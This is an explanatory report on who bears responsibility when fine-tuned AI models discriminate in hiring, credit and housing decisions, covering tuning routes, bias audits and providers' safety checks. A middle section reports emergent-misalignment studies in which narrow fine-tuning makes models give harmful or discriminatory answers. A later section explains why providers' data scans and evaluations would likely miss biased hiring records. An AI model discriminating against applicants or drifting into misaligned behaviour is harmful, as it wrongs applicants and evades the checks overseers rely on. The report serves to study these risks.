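# Responsibility for Hiring, Credit and Housing Decisions Made by Customer Fine-Tuned AI Models

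## Fine-tuned models, the companies involved and the decisions they affect

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's internal parameters and so its behaviour. The existing model is usually a foundation model, a large model that its maker trained on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". A company can fine-tune a foundation model to sort invoices, to write in a house style, or to help with consequential decisions, which grant, deny or price something important, such as a job, a loan or a home.

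Several companies may have contributed to an unlawful or mistaken hiring, credit or housing decision. The model company trained the base model, and the tuning customer trained it further on its own records. A software vendor may have packaged the result, and the employer or bank that rejected the applicant may only have bought the product. Who is responsible depends a good deal on technical facts, such as who chose the training examples and who could see the model's outputs.

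### What the training changes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. The model company first sets them by pretraining the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training then turn it into a usable assistant, as Anthropic's *Glossary* describes for its model, Claude. A customer's fine-tuning starts from the resulting model.

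In supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, the customer supplies example inputs, each paired with the output it wants. For hiring, the input might be a job description with an application, and the output might be a recruiter's recorded decision to interview or reject the applicant. Google Cloud describes training as adjusting the model's weights to narrow the gap between its predictions and the customer's outputs. The usual measure of the gap is the average of −log(p) over all the examples, where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. If the recorded decision is a rejection, the example adds 1.20 to the total when the model gave rejection a 30% probability, but only 0.11 when it gave 90%.

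That sum doesn't depend on whether the recruiter was right. A rejection counts as one to reproduce even if the firm misjudged a strong candidate or acted for an illegal reason. Anthropic's glossary says that fine-tuning requires careful thought about the data and its effect on a model's biases.

Many services leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for its Foundry platform, calls this technique low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a block of weights arranged in an 8,000 by 8,000 grid, 64 million numbers in all, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000. Training changes only the 256,000 numbers in the thin grids, 0.4% as many as in the block. Google Cloud explains that the result is a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original ones. Much of the legal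 difficulty arises because the add-on does nothing without the base model but may change what that model decides.

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a scoring rule instead of example answers. The model generates several responses to each prompt, the customer's rule scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses that score well. On Google's platform, a customer can combine up to 16 such rules, and a few dozen prompts may be enough. One advantage over training on old records is that the customer has had to write down what it was rewarding, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct a decision later.

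Companies can also adapt a model to their business without changing its weights, through prompting or retrieval. Prompting means adding instructions to the text sent to the model with each request, such as "prefer candidates with a forklift licence". Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation, finds documents relevant to each request and gives them to the model along with the question. An employer could use it to connect a model to its staff handbook. With both methods, a person can later read the text the model received, though not how the model weighed it. After fine-tuning, what the model learned from past decisions is stored in its weights, which nobody can read as a list of criteria.

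Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and to try tuning if errors persist and they have about 100 or more labelled examples. Tuning also lets a model learn from far more examples than a prompt can hold. Gemini 4, Google's newest model family, accepts about a million tokens in one request, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A token is a word or part of one, and Anthropic estimates that Claude's tokens average about 3.5 English characters.

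### Three routes, and who holds what

The simplest arrangement is the model company's own tuning service. The customer uploads its examples, and the model company trains the model on its own machines, stores the tuned weights there and runs the model whenever the customer sends a request. The model company therefore holds the data, the weights and the outputs, but the contract determines who has the right to use them. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for instance, material that a customer supplies for tuning counts as the customer's content.

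A customer on this route depends on the model company's product decisions. OpenAI closed its self-serve tuning platform to new users on 7 May 2026 and will stop all new tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. A tuned model runs only as long as its base model, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but the rest will lose access. An employer that used a tuned GPT-4.1 to reject an applicant in December 2026 could be unable to run the model again to test it by the time a claim reaches court.

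The second route is through a cloud platform, which rents out computing and offers models from several makers. The customer keeps its data in its own storage account on the platform. What it gets back depends on whether the base model is open, meaning that its maker has published the weights. Gemini is closed, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that a tuned Gemini model appears as an endpoint in the customer's own project. An endpoint is an address to which the customer's software sends requests. For open models, the platform saves the tuned weights in the customer's storage, and the customer may export them and run them elsewhere, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), copies the base model and trains the copy. When AWS launched tuning for Claude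 3 Haiku, it said that only the customer could access the copy.

The cloud company's machines produce the outputs, and the model company may see none of them. Anthropic's terms state that the technology behind its models on Bedrock and Google's cloud gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs there. The terms make an exception for models Anthropic designates "Covered Models", where it may retain both and review them for safety, regardless of any earlier promise about retention. Google monitors the use of Gemini for abuse. Since November 2026 it has let resellers attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that one user's violation need not lead to action against the whole account. Microsoft's cheaper "global" training option sends data and weights to whichever region does the training.

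On the third route, the customer downloads open weights and tunes them on machines it owns or rents. The customer then holds the data, weights and outputs, and the model company knows nothing about them unless someone tells it. Tuning a model this way used to require specialist staff. Digital Watch's *Claude Code expands automated AI fine tuning for businesses* reports that Anthropic's coding tool can now tune open models for small firms without that expertise, handling the process from hardware selection onwards.

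In practice, these routes overlap. Microsoft lets customers import open models they have tuned themselves and run them on the servers of another company, Fireworks AI. Google's platform lets customers start from a model that someone else has already modified and posted on a public repository such as Hugging Face. A firm that starts from such a model builds on the work of an earlier tuner it may never have dealt with.

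### What customers can tune at the end of 2026

Customers mostly cannot fine-tune the best models. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its API, the interface other firms' software uses to call Claude, although customers may ask about it. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, while AWS's *Models at a glance* lists the Claude 5 generation for ordinary use. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, Google has had no tunable model in its direct developer service since May 2025 and sends customers to its cloud platform.

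| Where | What customers can tune | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own service | Older models, for active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, own API | Nothing as standard | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite; open models including Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.8 27B | November 2026 |
| AWS, Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models; Meta's Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3; Claude 3 Haiku | July 2026 |
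| Microsoft, Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview; Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and other open models in public preview | May 2026 |

No model from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 generations appears here. The AWS and Microsoft lists are some months old, and Google's announcements of the Gemini 4 models do not mention tuning, which does not prove it is unavailable. A cloud platform can also keep offering fine-tuning after the model company has begun to withdraw it. In February, davevoutila (2026) told existing customers that they could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini on Foundry, in the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*.

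A firm that wants to tune a model on its own hiring or lending records is therefore likely to use a smaller or older closed model, or an open one. If model companies keep withdrawing their own tuning services, tuning will shift to routes where they know least about how customers use their models.

### The parties and three kinds of responsibility

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies in the chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The first two correspond to the model company and the tuning customer. An integrator builds a model into a product, as a software vendor does, and a deployer uses the product in its work. Cloud and hosting companies also belong on the list, since they may hold the weights and run the model without having designed it or the product. Applicants have usually chosen only the company they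 applied to.

One firm can fill several of these roles. The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, assigns duties by role and places the heaviest on the "provider", which is whoever develops an AI system or model and markets it, or puts a system into service, under its own name. The model company is often the provider of the model but not of the hiring tool that a customer builds on it.

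Teichmann argues for dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Those who design and train a foundation model would be responsible for its transparency and safety, and those who adapt or deploy it would manage the risks of their particular use. This is a sensible starting point, because the customer chooses the tuning records and the model company cannot inspect records it never receives. But the argument is about compliance duties, and a rejected applicant may care more about who pays compensation.

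Regulatory duties are a company's obligations under a statute that a public authority enforces, such as keeping documentation, testing for risks or arranging human oversight. A company can breach them and be fined before anyone has been harmed. Liability to the injured person is separate, and arises when an applicant brings a claim, for example for discrimination, and asks for compensation or a new decision. A company can lose such a claim even if its documentation is complete.

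Contractual liability between the companies determines whether the firm that paid the applicant can recover the money from another company, often through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. The amount recovered may be small. For beta (trial) services, Anthropic's terms provide no indemnity and cap its liability at $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is lower. An employer that paid $40,000 in fees for a beta service and settled with rejected applicants for $300,000 could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic. The cap does not reduce what the applicants can demand, since they never agreed to it.

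### Two cases

Two invented cases make the rules easier to compare. In both, one company made the 70-billion-parameter model and a separate cloud company hosts it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would fit, and Google, AWS and Microsoft all list it for tuning.

**Case A.** An employer that hires in both the European Union and the United States tunes the model on 20,000 of its own past hiring decisions. Each record contains an application, the job description and the outcome, and is 1,000 tokens long. Google's platform counts training tokens as the tokens in the dataset times the number of passes, so three passes come to 20,000 × 1,000 × 3, or 60 million. The dataset's 20 million tokens are about nineteen times what Gemini 4 can take in one request, so the employer could not have put all the data into a prompt. The employer then uses the tuned model to screen its own applicants, and its recruiters read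 only the applications that the model lets through.

**Case B.** A software vendor does the same tuning, on the same scale, with hiring decisions it collected from earlier clients. It sells the result to employers as a screening tool under its own brand. An employer that buys the tool uses it on applicants in the same two markets, but did not choose the training records and does not hold the weights.

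In Case A, the employer both fine-tunes the model and uses it, and it is the only company that knows what went into the records. In Case B, the vendor knows what went into the records, while the employer makes the decision and knows the applicants and the job. In both cases, the model company made a general model and may never learn that anyone is using it for hiring.

Credit and housing decisions can involve the same arrangement. A lender might fine-tune the same model on past loan applications, in which case US law also requires it to give rejected applicants a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. A landlord might fine-tune the model on past rental applications, or buy a tenant-screening tool from a vendor that has done so.

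## How fine-tuning changes decisions about people

A fine-tuned model may treat groups of people differently because the base model already did, because the fine-tuning data contains past discrimination, or because something in an application acts as a proxy for age, race or disability. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training examples didn't cover. Finding the source of a difference is a first step towards determining which company caused it.

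### What the base model brings

Most of the evidence comes from matched pairs, in which a researcher gives the model two applications that are identical except for one attribute and compares the answers. US housing enforcers used this method long before language models existed. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains that they sent buyers who had similar backgrounds and needs but differed in, for example, race, to see whether agents recommended the same homes.

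*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 6,006 real US job postings, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. Only the names differed, and the model decided whether to offer a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. An earlier experiment at 108 large US companies had measured a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Llama 3.3 70B, which would fit Cases A and B, showed no significant difference by race but favoured women.

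These results differ from those of earlier audits. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) found that models often favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, though the result shifted with the wording of the prompt. There is less recent evidence on age. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine slightly favoured older ones. The question was about workers in general, and a model might still choose differently between two CVs.

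Some of these leanings come from the training that the model company gives a model after pretraining. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten assistants with their pretrained versions. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 US occupations, using CVs that stated gender, race and disability. The later training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the pretrained models had barely responded to these details, or to qualifications. Across all 20 assistants in the study, the assistants chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

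Wang and colleagues could look for a cause in one model family, Olmo 3, because its developer publishes the training data. Among its safety examples, those arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. Customers who fine-tune a model have no control over that data, and with most models they cannot read it.

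*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave models mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race. With a simple prompt, three models produced interest-rate gaps at least as large as the 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points) that an earlier study had found in real lending. Adding financial detail generally narrowed the gaps.

### What past decisions add

A model can learn discrimination from past decisions because reproducing it lowers the training loss. Suppose an employer's records contain equal numbers of younger and older applicants with the same qualifications, and recruiters interviewed 30% of the younger ones and 18% of the older ones. A model that ignored age would do best by giving everyone a 24% chance of an interview, with an average loss (−log p) of 0.551. A model that used age would give the two groups 30% and 18%, with an average loss of 0.541. The difference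 is small, but it recurs across the whole dataset, so training favours the model that uses age.

Few published experiments compare a model's decisions about people before and after fine-tuning. Two from April 2026, one on housing and one on credit, come close. There appears to be no such experiment on a language model that an employer has tuned on its own hiring decisions, as in Case A.

The housing experiment in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* used records from a non-profit organisation that works with people living on the streets. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predict which of four levels of housing, from the street to permanent supportive housing, each client would reach. They fine-tuned it on 75% of the 471 clients and tested it on another 15%, about 71 people. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 23.2%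 to 70.2%. To measure fairness, they compared each race and gender group's rate of correct predictions with the overall rate and averaged the differences over the housing levels.

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to predict credit default from 30,000 customer records. They measured the difference between two groups in the share of people the model predicted would repay. They also trained conventional machine-learning models on the same data.

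| Study | Prediction | Gap before tuning (points) | Gap after tuning (points) | Gap in conventional models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Housing level, race and gender groups | 1.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | The same, with summaries of caseworkers' notes | 3.9 | 2.1 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Loan default, by age | 1.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Loan default, by sex | 8.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

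In both experiments, tuning on the plain records brought the language model's gap close to the one conventional models learned from the same data, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it. Li and colleagues ran six such comparisons, including predictions of income and reoffending, and tuning narrowed the gap in five. Cleaning the records first with established methods for removing bias reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps by a further 41% on average. The customer's choice of records therefore seems to matter more than whether it tunes the model.

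The housing figures call for some caution because the test covered 71 people, and dividing them by race, gender and housing level leaves very small groups. Some of the increase may also come from how the measure works. A model that gave every client the same answer would score a perfect zero, and the tuned model had at least begun to give clients different answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the records also contributed, since they covered about four men for every woman.

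Both experiments trained on recorded outcomes: whether a customer repaid, or where a client ended up living. Those outcomes can reflect past unfairness, but nobody's opinion of the applicant decided them directly. In a hiring dataset, the label is often the recruiter's own decision, so a model can become more accurate by copying the recruiter's discrimination more closely.

Older studies disagree about how much of a base model's bias survives tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that bias in image models tended to persist even when the new data did not contain it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that image models inherited bias, but could correct it with fairly small changes to the tuning data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) studied text tasks, such as identifying people's occupations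 from their biographies, and found that bias in the tuning data explained more of the final result than bias in the base model did. The 2026 experiments fit this last finding better.

### Details that stand in for age or race

Deleting the age or race column from the records doesn't stop a fine-tuned model from learning to discriminate. A graduation year shows an applicant's approximate age, a gap in employment may reflect an illness, and an address can indicate race. If past decisions went against applicants of a certain age, health status or race, these details help predict those decisions, and the model will learn to use them.

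*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment on this, tested mortgage decisions. It used real applications that US lenders had denied in 2023 to build 8,373 matched pairs. Both versions in a pair had the same income, debts and loan, but one described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The prompt never mentioned the applicant's race. Llama-3.1-8B denied the version with the actual neighbourhood 12.0 percentage points more often on average, and 20.6 points more often for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

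The team ran the same pairs through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had tuned for finance, and the average gap was smaller, at 8.8 points. But the tuned model's reasons for denial differed between the paired versions. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Georgia that it denied in both versions, insufficient cash was listed as a reason for 50.0% of the originals and 19.4% of the copies placed in White neighbourhoods. The base model had no significant difference for that reason in any state. An auditor who compared only denial rates would have missed this difference and concluded that the tuning helped.

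The prompts left out credit scores and savings, which a lender would have, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they lacked better information. The researchers also used a fixed prompt format that the models' makers had not used in training. Both choices could have affected the size of the gaps.

Llama-3.1-8B also favoured Black names more strongly than any other model in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues. So the same model can favour a group on one task, when the clue is a name, and disadvantage it on another, when the clue is a neighbourhood. A model company's published hiring test is weak evidence of how the model will treat people in lending, and a customer who relies on that test for another purpose hasn't tested its own use.

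Instructions don't reliably remove the effect. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to ignore the neighbourhood, the gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 8.8 to 8.2 in the finance-tuned version. Asking the models to act as fair-lending examiners widened both gaps.

In renting, the way a person writes may be a clue to their race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes voice as a critical mechanism of housing discrimination, and reports that language models now screen tenants' messages and summarise applications. A landlord who fine-tunes a model on past correspondence may train it to repeat earlier reactions to dialect, even if the correspondence doesn't record anyone's race.

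### Side effects of unrelated tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a case closer to lending, in which fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

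Those studies measured harmful answers in general. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored discrimination separately, in eight open models that they tuned on thirteen datasets. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model gave discriminatory answers to 10% of the questions before tuning, a shift of 0.33 would take it to about 40%. Tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions that researchers usually ask but a shift in discrimination of 0.18, so a customer that ran only the usual test would have missed the change.

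The same datasets had very different effects on different models. The average shift in discrimination was 0.698 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.333 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.014 for Gemma-4-31B and effectively zero for Qwen3.8-27B. The last three are on Google Cloud's tuning list, so a customer choosing from it could take on a large risk or almost none without knowing it. The Qwen result may be due more to the tuning method than to the model itself, because Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, the add-on technique, which leaves much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

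Most of these datasets contained bad advice or other harmful material, because the experiment needed data that would cause the shift. When the researchers tuned the models on the same prompts with proper answers, the shift was close to zero. An employer with clean, ordinary records faces less risk than the headline figures imply.

Fine-tuning on appropriate examples isn't entirely safe. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tuned four small models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex was reasonable, such as selecting animals for breeding. They then asked the models about gender equality among people, including at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%, while scores on general safety tests hardly changed. The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the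 training examples, which makes the effect easier to produce. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

They found a weaker version of this effect in Dolly, a public dataset that many developers use for tuning. They picked 391 harmless questions that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models tuned on these gave more unfair answers about social groups than models tuned on 391 random Dolly examples. One test question asked which applicant to avoid so as not to hire someone unreliable, and the options included an older, a disabled and an immigrant applicant. Hiring records consist almost entirely of choices between people, so models tuned on them may be especially prone to this kind of transfer.

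In the privacy experiment, adding general safety examples to the tuning data did not reliably help, but adding 50 good examples from the affected subject did. The customer first has to guess which subject that is. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that tuning for coding on harmless data, using efficient methods of the same kind as LoRA, lowered overall safety and fairness compared with the base models.

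These effects are hard to assign to one company because the customer's data sets off the change, but how far it goes depends on a model that someone else built. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a model's score after narrow tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which suggests that the base model contributes. But good behavior before tuning may not protect a model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had been markedly better behaved beforehand still became misaligned after narrow tuning.

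### Separating the two contributions

The most direct way to separate the contributions is to run the base model and the tuned model on the same matched applications. Take 1,000 real applications, remove the names, and make two versions of each, one that reads as coming from a 35-year-old and one from a 55-year-old, with the same qualifications and relevant experience. Give all 2,000 to both models with identical prompts and settings. An invented result might look like this:

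| Model | Younger applicants advanced | Older applicants advanced | Gap | Ratio, older to younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 27% | 3 points | 0.90 |
| Tuned | 30% | 18% | 12 points | 0.60 |

Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. The base model's ratio was 0.90, while the tuned model's was 0.60, below the threshold. To meet it, the tuned model would have had to advance 24% of the older applicants, or 60 more in every 1,000. Of the 12-point gap, 3 points were already present in the base model and 9 appeared with the tuning. The 1978 federal guidelines that set out the rule covered race, sex and ethnic origin but not age, so the rule is only a convenient benchmark here.

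In practice, fine-tuning can also narrow a disparity. Agarwal and colleagues report denial rates which imply that Llama-3.1-8B approved 45.3% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 66.0% of the same applications when they were placed in White neighbourhoods, a ratio of 0.69. The finance-tuned version approved 49.6% and 62.7%, a ratio of 0.79. If the four-fifths rule used in hiring applied to loans, both models would fall short, and most of the problem would have come from the base model.

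The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, counts only the pairs in which the two versions get different answers. If the younger version does better in b pairs and the older in c, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose the base model's 3-point gap across 1,000 applications came from 60 pairs one way and 30 the other. The statistic is 9.3, so the gap is probably real. With only 100 applications, the same proportions would give a split of 6 to 3 and a statistic of 0.4, which is too small to rule out chance.

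Even a large test may show that the gap widened with tuning but not whether the cause was the recruiters' decisions, a shortage of older applicants in the data or chance in the training run. Tuning a second copy on the same applications with corrected outcomes would help to identify the cause, as would repeating the training with different random settings. The base model is also an imperfect basis for comparison, since it may be poor at the task. Lee and colleagues' untuned model was right less often than a random guess among four options would be, so no sensible organisation would have used it to place anyone.

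Real applications also differ in more ways than matched ones. Older applicants may have longer CVs, older qualifications and different ways of describing their work, so a model that passes the matched test could still reject them more often in practice. A model that fails the test could reject older applicants no more often than younger ones, if the older applicants are better qualified.

A test's setup can influence the result as much as the attribute under study. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an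 audit, so a clean result may not carry over to live applications. The lack of significant differences doesn't contradict the findings of Gao and colleagues, who ran 24,024 pairs on each model and could detect much smaller gaps.

A hiring tool may also contain more than one model. In the résumé-screening experiment in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), most of the unfairness came from the model that summarised the applications, and the deciding model's output largely reflected those summaries. If a vendor tuned only the deciding model, swapping it for the base version would miss the main cause of the unfairness.

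A ratio of 0.60 does not prove that anyone broke the law. Liability for disparate impact also depends on whether the employer can justify its practice, and a court may divide blame quite differently from the 3 points and 9 points in the table.

### The test in Cases A and B

In Case A, the employer can run the whole comparison itself. It has the 20,000 records and access to the tuned model, and if the base model is Llama 3.3 70B, it can download the original weights. It can also use the records to compare how often its recruiters interviewed older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. If the results matched the invented table, the employer could hardly blame the model company for more than the first 3 points, because the other 9 appeared after tuning on records the employer chose. Its recruiters probably wouldn't notice the problem, because they never read the applications the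 model rejects.

In Case B, the vendor can run the same test, but its records hold the decisions of other companies' recruiters, for other jobs, and it may not know how those recruiters worked. The employer that bought the tool can send matched applications through it and find the ratio of 0.60. It can't find the 0.90 unless the vendor says which base model it used and what instructions it added. The employer would know that the tool treats older applicants worse, and could stop using it, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to show that the tuning caused this.

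## What model companies check when customers fine-tune

A company that runs a tuning service could notice discrimination when the customer uploads its records, when training finishes or while the tuned model is in use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual checks at these stages, which are filtering the data, testing the tuned model and moderating its use. Companies built these checks mainly to stop models from producing dangerous or hateful text. Microsoft said it wanted to keep bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. An employer with biased hiring records is not a bad actor in this sense, and its model may discriminate without producing any offensive text.

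### Scanning the uploaded records

Services first check that they can read the file. Microsoft confirms that it has the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 megabytes. The 20 million tokens in Case A would be well under that limit, at roughly 70 megabytes. AWS's *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models* sets a default limit of 10,000 records for Claude 3 Haiku and the newer Llama models, so the employer would have to ask AWS to raise it. That request would concern the number of records, not their content. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* attributes failed jobs to permissions, file locations, formatting and size. It doesn't mention content, though AWS may still screen it.

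Microsoft also scans the content of the records. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds content above a set severity level, the training job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused it. The customer pays nothing for the failed job and cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft described these checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so they may not apply to open models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

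Ayala (2025) quoted a rejection message in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. The message included a count of 70 violent items and some sample line numbers, which suggests that the scan checks records one at a time. Ayala's organisation needed those records to train a classifier and already had permission to change the filters on its deployed models, but the scan still stopped the job.

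OpenAI rejects some uploads as an "unsafe training file". In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer insisted that the data was clean and complained that the company had not explained what triggers a rejection. Google Cloud says its tuning service can drop individual examples and give the customer a reason for each, but doesn't say whether safety is one of the reasons.

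### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including hate, threats, propaganda, sexual content and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks deployment, and the customer can see which categories were responsible. None of the 13 measures whether a model gives different groups different outcomes. The closest category is hate, which OpenAI defines as content that promotes hatred on grounds such as race, gender or disability, though the listed grounds don't include age.

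Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores its responses in the same four categories as the data scan. Microsoft defines the content in its "hate and fairness" category as language or imagery about social groups, so a hiring model that answers "reject" produces nothing that falls under it. Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the result, deployable or not deployable.

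On Google's platform, a customer can turn on an automatic evaluation after tuning and choose what it measures. Google Cloud's sample code scores fluency and sends the results to the customer's storage. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic promises that the tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful outputs and that training data stays within the customer's AWS environment. That is an assurance about the method, and Anthropic could give it without seeing any customer's data.

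Whether a tuned model passes can also depend on details that have little to do with the data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a new model failed even though it was trained with the same settings on a dataset that had previously passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned versions of two base models and found that safety scores shifted with seemingly unimportant choices in the training setup, such as the random seed.

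OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations and to set aside part of the training dataset for them. In hiring, the records set aside contain decisions by the same recruiters as the training records, so a model that copies those recruiters' discrimination will score better. The customer would need separate tests for fairness. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers could have run such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directed users to a tool called Promptfoo.

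### Monitoring and suspension

Once the model is running, automated classifiers may examine requests and responses. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among its safeguards. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that its filters can block a harmful response but don't directly influence the model's behaviour, so a filter that never blocks a rejection doesn't change whom the model rejects.

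How much text a service keeps, and who may read it, varies by model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the rules for Bedrock, and its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers customised versions of Amazon's own models. Microsoft describes its arrangement for other companies' models on Foundry.

| Service and model | What the service keeps for these checks | Who may read it |
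|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days | Automated analysis only |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers | AWS staff may review flagged traffic |
| SageMaker, customised Nova models | No inputs or outputs | No human reviewer |
| Foundry, other companies' models | No inputs or outputs | Automated screening, if the customer has it switched on |

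Bedrock customers cannot tune the models in the first two rows. AWS therefore checks the most capable models most closely, because it fears serious misuse of them, and checks less closely the older and open models that an employer could train on its hiring records. Neither AWS nor Microsoft shares customers' inputs and outputs under these arrangements with the outside company that made the model.

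If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder to ask how they use the service, and it may suspend access if they don't reply or comply. Because this system starts from the text that passes through the model, a rejected applicant's complaint would not reach AWS through it.

### Why biased hiring records would probably pass

Recruiters at the employer in the earlier example interviewed 30% of younger applicants and 18% of equally qualified older ones. If the employer's 20,000 records were split evenly by age, they would include interviews for 3,000 younger and 1,800 older applicants. A fair file with the same number of interviews would have 2,400 for each group. Turning the biased file into the fair one would require changing 600 younger applicants' interviews to rejections and 600 older applicants' rejections to interviews. The other 18,800 records, or 94% of the file, would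 stay the same.

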